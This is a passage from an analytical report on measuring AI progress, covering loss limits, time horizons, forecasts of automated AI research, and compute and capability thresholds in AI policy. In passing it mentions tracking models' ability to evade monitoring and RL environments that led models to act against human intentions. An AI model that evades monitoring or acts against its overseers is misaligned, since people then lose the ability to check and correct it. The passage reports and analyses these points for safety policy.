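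This could hide a fall in loss. Suppose an older model needs 50,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem and a better predictor needs only 5,000. Both would get the same score on a benchmark that allows 50,000 tokens. If the hypothesis is right, tests that allow only short answers should show a clearer break in 2026 than the indices do. METR describes such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports, so the hypothesis is still a conjecture.

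In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, which could be a mundane reason why the loss itself began to fall faster. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. That date is close to the bend in METR's chart. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months after Spud, which left enough time for another large training run or several overlapping ones. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but considers it the default that any alternative would have to improve on.

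If gw is right, 0.156 a year is a poor guide to the future, because a company can work through a backlog only once. The average over the whole period since GPT-3.5 might be a better guide. METR's two slopes imply roughly 0.045 a year. At that rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about a year and a half.

Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. A small sample of one company's code could favour recent models if, for example, their training data contained more code in a similar style.

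Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, gives some independent evidence of a speed-up, because a quirk of OpenAI's test set could not have affected it. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The weaker speed-up also fits gw's account, in which the long delay was specific to OpenAI.

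### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that each AI company accept "common limits" on loss and other measurements. A company that reached a limit would stay there until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough to go on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has endorsed the idea.

Loss has advantages for this purpose. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers it much better than a limit on compute, because much of the recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which supports this claim. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained informative while many benchmarks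 became obsolete.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, included the company's loss curve in his reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that researchers can use, for instance, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he finds that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains in detail.

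His first objection is that a limit on loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. Kaplan thinks loss tends to show the least a model can do, but not the most.

Companies could also evade the limit with little effort by changing their training in a way that raises the loss without making the model less capable. For example, if a model spread a tenth of its probability evenly over its whole vocabulary, it would still rank every token in the same order, but its loss would rise by about 0.1, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

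A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, and says there is evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

A common number would also be hard to set in practice, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units. Only the shapes of their curves are comparable, not individual values such as a loss of 0.80. A shared limit would need a shared test set, which the companies would have to keep out of all their training data.

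Kaplan still supports publishing loss figures. He also wants companies to track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Since Pachocki's proposal already allows for "other measurements", he and Kaplan differ mainly over how much weight to give loss.

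Kaplan's last measure, the speed-up of AI research, is a true multiple. But its baseline is how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

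## Forecasts of automated AI research in different units

Forecasters have used several of these units to predict when AI will take over AI research. Some think AI must first become about 20 times better and others think 80,000 times better, but many of their predicted dates are within a few years of each other.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which several later models built on, used effective compute to measure the gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing it takes four years, or less if partly automated research speeds up the growth. The size of the gap was largely guesswork, because no test of an AI system shows how much more effective compute it would need to automate every task.

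METR's time horizons gave forecasters a measured quantity to extrapolate. The AI Futures Project used them in April 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task about a year later. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A company with this AI could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for each of its human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

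Both forecasters started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of 1.5 months of human work, 1,000 times as long. Eli Lifland thought it would need ten years, 80,000 times as long. Both got a median date of 2027 from this forecasting model, but their overall forecasts, which allowed for things the model left out, were 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland.

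Ryan Greenblatt was more cautious in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days, which put 80% success on one-month tasks four years away. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so reaching one month would take a 400-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings. Greenblatt expected AI research to speed up substantially around that point but thought full automation would take longer, with a 15% chance by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033.

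The AI Futures Model of December 2025 returned to effective compute, but used time horizons to estimate how much of it AI would need. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed both the threshold and the rate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave the most weight to a third unit, coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

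| Forecast | Quantity | Threshold | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | 80% horizon | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 2027 |
| Lifland, April 2025 | 80% horizon | 10 years | 4.5 months | 2027 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 80% horizon | 1 month | 170 days | 2029, for the threshold only |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Effective compute, set by 80% horizon | 3 years | 5.5 months | late 2029 |
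| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Effective compute, set by 80% horizon | 1 year | 4 months | mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Coding uplift minus 1 | 19 | 5 months | about May 2028 |

The last date is a plain extrapolation from Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates. The full model adds effects such as AI speeding up its own development.

### What a wrong threshold costs

Under steady exponential growth, even a large error in the threshold has a limited effect on the forecast date. For each factor of two by which the forecaster set the threshold too low, automated AI research arrives one doubling time later than forecast, whether they expected a thousandfold or a millionfold improvement.

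Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of anywhere from about 3 to 125 years of human work. The highest estimate is about 40 times the lowest, but the gap is only 5.4 doublings, which would take 19 months at 3.6 months per doubling or 38 months at seven. Kokotajlo later lowered his estimate from 3 years to 1, which widens the gap to seven doublings, or 25 and 49 months at the same two rates.

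Kokotajlo's April revision also shows that the growth rate can matter more than the threshold. If the time horizon grows steadily from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, cutting the threshold from three years to one brings the date forward by 9 months, while cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings it forward by 18 months.

The rule works only if the doubling time stays constant. Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial weight to a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a little weight to a trend in which each takes 10% more. The table applies these trends to three thresholds, starting in March 2025 with a first doubling of 4.5 months. The highest threshold is the top of Lifland's 80% range. The dates leave out the supplement's other adjustments, such as the time needed to make the AI cheaper and faster.

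| 80% horizon required | Increase | Steady doublings | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1,000-fold | December 2028 | August 2027 | February 2031 |
| 10 years | 80,000-fold | April 2031 | April 2028 | March 2039 |
| 1,200 years | 9.6 million-fold | November 2033 | August 2028 | August 2055 |

The forecast dates for the lowest and highest thresholds are five years apart if growth is steady, one year apart if it accelerates and more than 24 years apart if it slows. The choice of threshold therefore matters much more to a forecaster who expects a slowdown than to one who expects acceleration.

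In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland argues that companies can't keep expanding their research staff and computing power at the present pace into the 2030s. He expects progress to slow if AI has not automated much of the research by then. The case for acceleration is more unusual because it depends on how the time horizon works as a unit.

### How a finite skill could give an unlimited horizon

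If a model succeeded at well over half of the tasks of every length, its 50% horizon would be infinite, because its success rate would never fall to 50%. Lifland expects this to happen eventually, because he thinks AI will become a heavy favourite against the best human at nearly any task. A horizon that doubles at fixed intervals always stays finite, so on this argument the doubling time must shorten at some point.

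He also gives a reason they might shorten gradually. Going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks may require many new skills, but someone who can already do a 100-year project knows how to plan, notice mistakes and change course, and may need to learn very little more for a 500-year one.

The same history can look steady on a capability index. Suppose a model starts with a one-hour horizon and an ECI score of 160, and gains 15 points every year. The first doubling of its horizon takes 5 points, and each later doubling takes 10% fewer points than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 50 points in total.

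| Time | ECI | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 160 | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 175 | 10 hours |
| 2 years | 190 | 2.5 working months |
| 3 years | 205 | 1,900 working years |
| 3 years 4 months | 210 | infinite |

The model gains the same number of ECI points each year, and nothing special happens to its abilities at 210. The horizon becomes infinite because, in this example, tasks stop getting harder for the model as they get longer. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would be a small, temporary case of this.

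The argument gives no date for the acceleration, and forecasters can't get one from past data. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon reaches infinity after 45 months. If each takes 5% less, it takes seven and a half years, and if each takes 1% less, more than 37. The first four doublings take 15.5, 16.7 and 17.7 months in the three cases, compared with 18 for a steady trend, and METR's estimates for individual models are far too noisy to tell these apart. Lifland says he originally chose 10% because it seemed roughly reasonable. He now bases the figure on his intuitions about the relative difficulty of long tasks, with some weight on fitting past data, and accepts that forecasters with other intuitions will get very different dates.

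The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised a problem with the definition. METR takes its task times from people who succeeded. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, that person takes an hour, and an AI succeeds at 30% of such tasks. The AI's 50% horizon is below an hour, although it does far better than people in general. An AI could therefore surpass people and still have a finite horizon on METR's measure. Lifland prefers to assume that the person would always finish eventually, which makes an infinite horizon easier to reach but moves the definition further from what METR measures.

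Greenblatt accepts that the doublings will shorten in the long run but doubts that this will matter much before AIs reach 80% success on one-month tasks. He argues that the skills people use for a task of a few months seem to carry over to one of a few years, but the skills for a day's or a week's work do not carry over to several months. He gave a 10 to 15% chance that shortening doublings would halve the average doubling time before AIs reach that point, and put Kokotajlo's estimate at about 35%. Lifland has raised his probability of accelerating growth from 45% in April 2025 to about 90% now, though he allows for a wide range of acceleration.

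### From the test to the workplace

A horizon measured on benchmark tasks may also be far longer than the horizon on real work. Naam compared the two in November 2026, using company data. At 80% success, the horizons he inferred from models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons on the original AI 2027 curve were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

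These ratios depend on which models one compares. Naam got a horizon of 26.7 hours when he used the best model available on 1 September instead of matching the models. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts those estimates at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

Twelve minutes is surprisingly short for agents that complete nearly half of the tasks lasting two to four hours. A rough check is to draw METR's logistic curve through OpenAI's success rates for two ranges of task length, placing each rate at the geometric mean of the range's endpoints. For October, the curve passes through 46% at 2.8 hours (tasks of two to four hours) and 35% at 5.7 hours (tasks of four to eight hours). For March, the rates at those lengths are 23% and 13%.

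| OpenAI's in-house horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This 16-minute result is close to Naam's, so his figure is a reasonable reading of the data. But the curve reaches 80% only at lengths far shorter than the shortest of these tasks, and a small change can shift the estimate a lot. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible as researchers set them, the agents' success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and 44%, and their 80% horizon would be 44 minutes.

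Naam also argues that the gap is widening because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. The table suggests this is true mainly at 80% success. Faster gains on the longer tasks flattened the curve and slowed the growth of the 80% horizon. At 50% success, the in-house horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than METR's recent trend. These figures are rough because each curve has only two points, but they make it risky to conclude from the 80% horizon alone that progress on real work is slow.

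The best reply to Naam is that the two horizons describe different work. METR uses clearly specified tasks, scores them automatically, and times people who are new to them. OpenAI's researchers know their own code and may ask for things that turn out to be impossible, and an AI classifier does the scoring. A ratio of 33 doesn't show that either measurement is wrong, but it is a good reason not to treat METR's chart as a measure of office work.

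Some forecasts already allowed for such a gap. Lifland's ten-year threshold applied to an extension of METR's tasks, and he considered it equivalent to only six months on real work timed with the best, highly motivated people. That is a 20-fold allowance, so Naam's factor of 33 would add less than one doubling to it. Greenblatt estimates a much smaller gap in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He puts horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies at only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and horizons on easy-to-check software tasks at around 20 times longer. He had expected the easy-to-check factor to be about four. His figures are for 50% success, so they don't directly contradict Naam's.

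If the ratio of 33 stays constant, it amounts to five doublings, which is a delay of 18 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months and 35 months if each takes seven. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields at different absolute levels, which gives some support to a constant ratio. If the ratio grows, the delay is not fixed. Starting from a time horizon of 16 minutes, OpenAI's agents would need 9.3 doublings to succeed at 80% of one-month tasks. They would reach that level in mid-2029 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, in September 2030 if each takes five, and in 2041 if each takes 19.

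### When research goes N times faster

A progress multiplier of 2 means that a company advances twice as fast with its AIs as the same people would without them from the same starting point. The size of the multiplier depends on how one measures progress. Suppose a company used to gain 15 index points a year, equivalent to a tenfold increase in effective compute, and now gains 30. Its yearly progress has doubled in index points and in factors of ten of effective compute. But effective compute now grows 100-fold a year instead of tenfold, so its yearly growth factor is ten times as large. People who say research goes "twice as fast" almost always mean progress on a logarithmic scale.

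Doubling research effort also does not keep progress at twice its old speed, because discoveries get harder to find. Suppose a field has accumulated ten years' worth of research, and its people add one more year's worth annually, so the stock grows by 10% a year. AI then doubles their effort, and growth rises to 20%. Ten years later the stock is 30 years' worth, and growth has fallen to 6.7%. People working alone would then manage 3.3%, so the multiplier is still 2, although progress is a third slower than before AI arrived. Lifland told AXRP that the model behind AI 2027 did not account for this and treated a twofold uplift as twofold progress. In the newer model, as in Davidson's, each further gain in efficiency requires more research.

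In the newer model, whether AI research then keeps accelerating depends on two numbers, β and *M*. Making software ten times as efficient requires multiplying accumulated research by 10^β. Each tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies research effort by 10^*M*, mostly through better "research taste", which means choosing and interpreting experiments well. If nothing else changes, accumulated research *R* grows at a rate proportional to *R*^(*M*/β). Growth is exponential when *M* equals β and faster than exponential when *M* is larger. With β at 2, progress gradually slows if *M* is 1.8 and keeps accelerating if *M* is 2.2. Lifland and his co-authors estimate *M* partly from surveys about how much better the top researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, so the evidence is much too imprecise to distinguish those two values.

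A multiplier is also awkward to double because 1 means no help. The amount of help is the multiplier minus 1, so it makes more sense to double that. Lifland and Jurkovic intended to subtract 1 when they estimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, but their code didn't. For a multiplier that rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the intended method gives 1.87 at the halfway point, while the code gave 3.06. The error moved the model's median date by about nine months.

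The forecast of August 2026 depends on the same subtraction. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, meaning AI added as much speed as the engineers had on their own. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, meaning AI would add 19 times their own speed. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at five months each. Using the full model's threshold of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. The starting value matters much more. Kokotajlo gave 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on present uplift, based on a METR experiment, and starting there gives 44 months. Without the subtraction, the difference between 1.04 and 2 would be less than one doubling.

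Uplift is difficult to measure because few engineers will now work without AI for an experiment, so forecasters often have to rely on self-reports. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers polls in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster. He had earlier used a factor of seven to explain most of the acceleration that METR found at the company. In the model he used, making each researcher seven times faster is equivalent to having 50 times as many researchers or 11 times as much computing power for experiments, and it makes overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast. On these figures, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI models.

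Tadepalli reports that, in OpenAI's survey of its own researchers, the median respondent was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same model, both answers imply that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast as they would with GPT-5.2, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%. The multipliers in the forecasts are relative to no AI, so if GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the comparable figure would be nearly 2. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher than the survey implies, but still far below seven.

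### How the forecasts have fared

AI 2027's forecast of time horizons was too fast for 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a reply pointed out that the scenario's accelerating curve reached four hours by the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026, less than a third of that. Greenblatt's 170-day trend implied 53 minutes by then, which was slightly too low. His trend was further off at 50% success, where it implied just under five hours and METR estimated about 12.

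Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measures they had predicted were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The figure depends on how the predictions are combined, since their averages across categories ranged from 58 to 66%, while the median individual prediction was at 84%.

By November, AI 2027 looked too slow on a different measure, the speed of AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's review of Anthropic that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August,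 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such an AI an even chance of arriving before 2029.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
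| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. Several use METR's review or Anthropic's own reports, and a mistake in either source would shift every date that relies on it. The earliest date needs particular care because even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November. The remaining runs are therefore ones the forecasters had thought very unlikely, which could mean that the model is wrong in a way that also affects its later predictions. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors without reaching strong conclusions.

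Tadepalli suggests that part of the acceleration may come from faster growth in computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause but did not rule this out, and a company has good reason to expand experimental compute when AI makes its researchers more productive. In the model he uses, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up progress 1.24-fold by itself. If Anthropic doubled its experimental compute this way, the remaining factor of about 1.5 in METR's 1.9-fold acceleration would come from everything else, including AI. He also stresses that evidence about automating AI research is of little use for predicting how soon AI will surpass experts in other fields, where data may be much harder to collect.

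Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: a higher ECI gives more research labour, more labour gives more total research effort, and more effort raises the ECI. He argues that if AI did not supply much extra labour, Anthropic's faster progress is evidence that the last stage is stronger than people thought, because the same effort produced more improvement. He thinks either explanation, extra AI labour or a stronger last stage, makes it more likely that progress will keep accelerating once AI does the research, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit it later.

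## Dangerous-capability thresholds and their units

Companies and governments use the same units to decide when a developer must test, restrict or report a model. A poor unit gives a forecaster the wrong date, but in a law or safety policy it can delay an obligation by years or impose it on models that pose little danger.

### A fixed line in training compute

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Training compute suits a law because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas capability tests come later and experts dispute what they measure.

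The threshold stays at 10²⁵ operations while training methods improve. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at the level a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could reach in August 2024, when the Act came into force. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, as Anson Ho and co-authors estimated for earlier models, a developer could reach that level today with about 8 × 10²³ operations, 1/13 of the threshold. At Aaron Scher's median rate of 16-fold a year, 1/640 of the threshold would be enough.

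A higher compute threshold starts to miss frontier models sooner. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, were trained with fewer.

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, which takes a delegated act rather than a new law. The threshold mainly determines whether the Commission or the developer has to make the case about a model's systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

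Anthropic's early safety policies tied testing to relative increases in effective compute. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. The second, from October 2024, kept the factor of four but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of improvements made after training.

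Effective compute includes algorithmic improvements, so this trigger doesn't become outdated the way a fixed compute threshold does. But the developer has to estimate effective compute, and the estimates vary widely. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute quadruples in six months. If algorithms improve 16-fold, it quadruples in less than four. At the rough exchange rate from Ho and colleagues' data, quadrupling effective compute slightly more than doubles a model's time horizon.

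The third version, from February 2026, dropped the number. Anthropic explains the change in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and between reports it must discuss any new model that is "significantly more capable" than those already covered. This wording can cover every kind of improvement, but an outsider can't calculate when it applies.

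### Two years of research in one

Anthropic also has a threshold for the speed of progress. AI can cross it either by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by speeding up progress enough to fit roughly two years of AI research into one.

Earlier versions of the policy expressed the second condition in effective compute. They put average growth between 2018 and 2024 at about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one, or twice the average pace, meant growth of 35² (roughly a thousandfold) in a year.

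The baseline matters as much as the multiple. Epoch AI's capability index has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. By that measure, the industry had almost doubled its pace before anyone thought AI was doing much of the research. The current policy avoids this problem by counting only acceleration that AI causes. The danger it addresses is a feedback loop, and more staff or chips could double the pace without starting one.

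Anthropic used to rule out this danger with a set of research tasks. In one, the model has to make a program run faster on a chip. Anthropic equated a 4-fold speed-up with one hour of expert work, a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours and a 300-fold speed-up with forty. Going from a 4-fold to a 200-fold speed-up therefore multiplies the speed by 50 but the hours by 8, while going from 200-fold to 300-fold multiplies the speed by 1.5 and the hours by 5.

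Claude Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard software around it and 427-fold with an experimental version, so better software produced a larger gain than a new model generation did. Mythos Preview beat top human performance on all the tasks, so they could no longer show that a model was below the threshold.

Anthropic therefore used the slope of its own capability index, the AECI, splitting the trend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The notes on the *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* list the slopes.

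| Trend split at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

With a threshold of 2, the ratio is just below, exactly on or far above the threshold, depending on where one splits the trend. The highest ratio is the least reliable, because its later slope of 67.4 points a year comes from an 11-point gain between only two models about two months apart. If Mythos Preview's score were 3 points too high, correcting it would lower the slope to about 49 and the ratio to about 3.1. Such an error is quite possible, since most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model and its score has wide error bars.

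Anthropic treats the slope as a way to rule acceleration out. If overall progress has not sped up, AI can't have sped it up. If it has, someone still has to find out why, and Anthropic gives four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace:

- Interviews with the staff involved traced the gains to human research, done without much help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public.
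- The slope reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution came from earlier models. What Mythos Preview adds to research will show up only in its successors.
- Technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, on a geometric average. Anthropic estimates that this speeds up overall progress less than twofold, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift.
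- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself shrank when the company looked into them.

The third reason depends on how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster, and others estimate a much larger effect. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making researchers work four times as fast would make progress 1.75 times as fast. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, that implies progress would double at a speed-up of about 5.6. Anthropic's figures imply a doubling at about 40, and progress only 1.3 times as fast at a speed-up of 4. A fourfold speed-up is therefore close to the threshold on Redwood's estimate but far from it on Anthropic's.

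Redwood Research considers a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely, and self-reports may not measure it. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated the real gain in labour productivity at about 1.6-fold, which would speed up progress by about a fifth. The essay lists the most likely explanations for the bend as a fluke, a company catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run.

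The later evidence is less reassuring. By October, METR found that the faster pace had continued and guessed that AI was the main cause, neither of which the April slope could have shown.

A slope is also slow to reflect a change in pace. If the true pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, a model released two months later scores only 2.5 points above the old trend, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Anthropic wants its threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, but estimating the slope reliably requires scores from several models released after the loop has begun.

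Other indicators could give an earlier warning. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14, including how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its research spending between labour and capital, and how often it uses AI for high-stakes decisions. The paper recommends combining indicators because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

### Seven months ahead of what?

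Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of the model's cybersecurity skills, which the company described as a leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a specialised version of its capability index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

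"Seven months ahead" means that a model on the trend line would have reached the same score seven months later. The number is the model's lead in index points divided by the trend's slope. The index's zero point and unit cancel out, so the result is meaningful even though "twice the index score" is not.

Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the index's trend doesn't give a multiple of capability. Seven months of progress would make time horizons 2.8 times as long if they doubled every 4.7 months, but 1.8 times as long if they doubled every eight months. The lead for a given score is also smaller when the trend is steeper. If the index had been rising twice as fast, the same score would have put Mythos Preview three and a half months ahead.

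Being ahead of a trend is different from being ahead of competitors. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected rivals to take another six to 18 months to release a similar model. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview.

That comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI also found to be very close to GPT-5.5. The later version that went to Anthropic's partners was much better at exploiting flaws. *How good is Mythos?* found the model on trend or a few weeks ahead in cyber skills, and essentially tied with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI notes that many benchmarks in early comparisons were nearly saturated, which hides differences between strong models. The number of months therefore depends on the version, the benchmarks and the trend line.

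Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding unknown flaws, so it counted reports. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, or 2.4 and 3.6 times the baseline. Counts are on a ratio scale, so these multiples are meaningful. But Anthropic's programme also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws is unclear, apart from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

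One version of the months measure needs only a ranking of models and their release dates, with no trend line. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared openly downloadable models with closed ones. It found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The measure also suits policy, because a developer can't withdraw an open model or enforce safeguards on it once people have downloaded it.

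### Cyber time horizons

AISI also applies METR's time-horizon method to cybersecurity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of self-contained exercises. AISI timed experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each model may use up to 2.5 million tokens per task, and AISI reports the model's 80% horizon as the headline figure.

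In February 2026 AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier had been a doubling every eight months. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

The suite has almost no hard tasks left. Its longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the data can't show at what task length it would start to fail. The token limit is there partly because, without it, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

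AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

| Measurement | Success rate | Token limit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | – | 8 months |
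| AISI, since late 2024 | 80% | 2.5 million | 4.7 months |
| The same, if 60% steeper | 80% | 50 million | about 2.9 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 50% | 2 million | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 50% | 2 million | 5.7 months |

Lyptus Research tested ten security professionals and found 50% horizons of about three hours for the best models, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

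Suppose a policy required restrictions once a model reached an 80% cyber horizon of 40 hours, a working week. A horizon that starts at 2 hours and doubles every 4.7 months would reach that threshold in about 20 months, while one that starts at 14 hours and doubles every 2.9 months would reach it in less than five. Both calculations describe the same models at different budgets, so a policy that states its threshold in hours also has to state the budget, preferably one that a determined attacker could afford.

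A threshold set in training compute can't reflect this difference, because the model uses the extra tokens after training. At the exchange rate used above, lengthening a horizon sevenfold through training would take about 25 times the effective compute. That rate comes from software tasks, so it is only a rough guide for cyber tasks.

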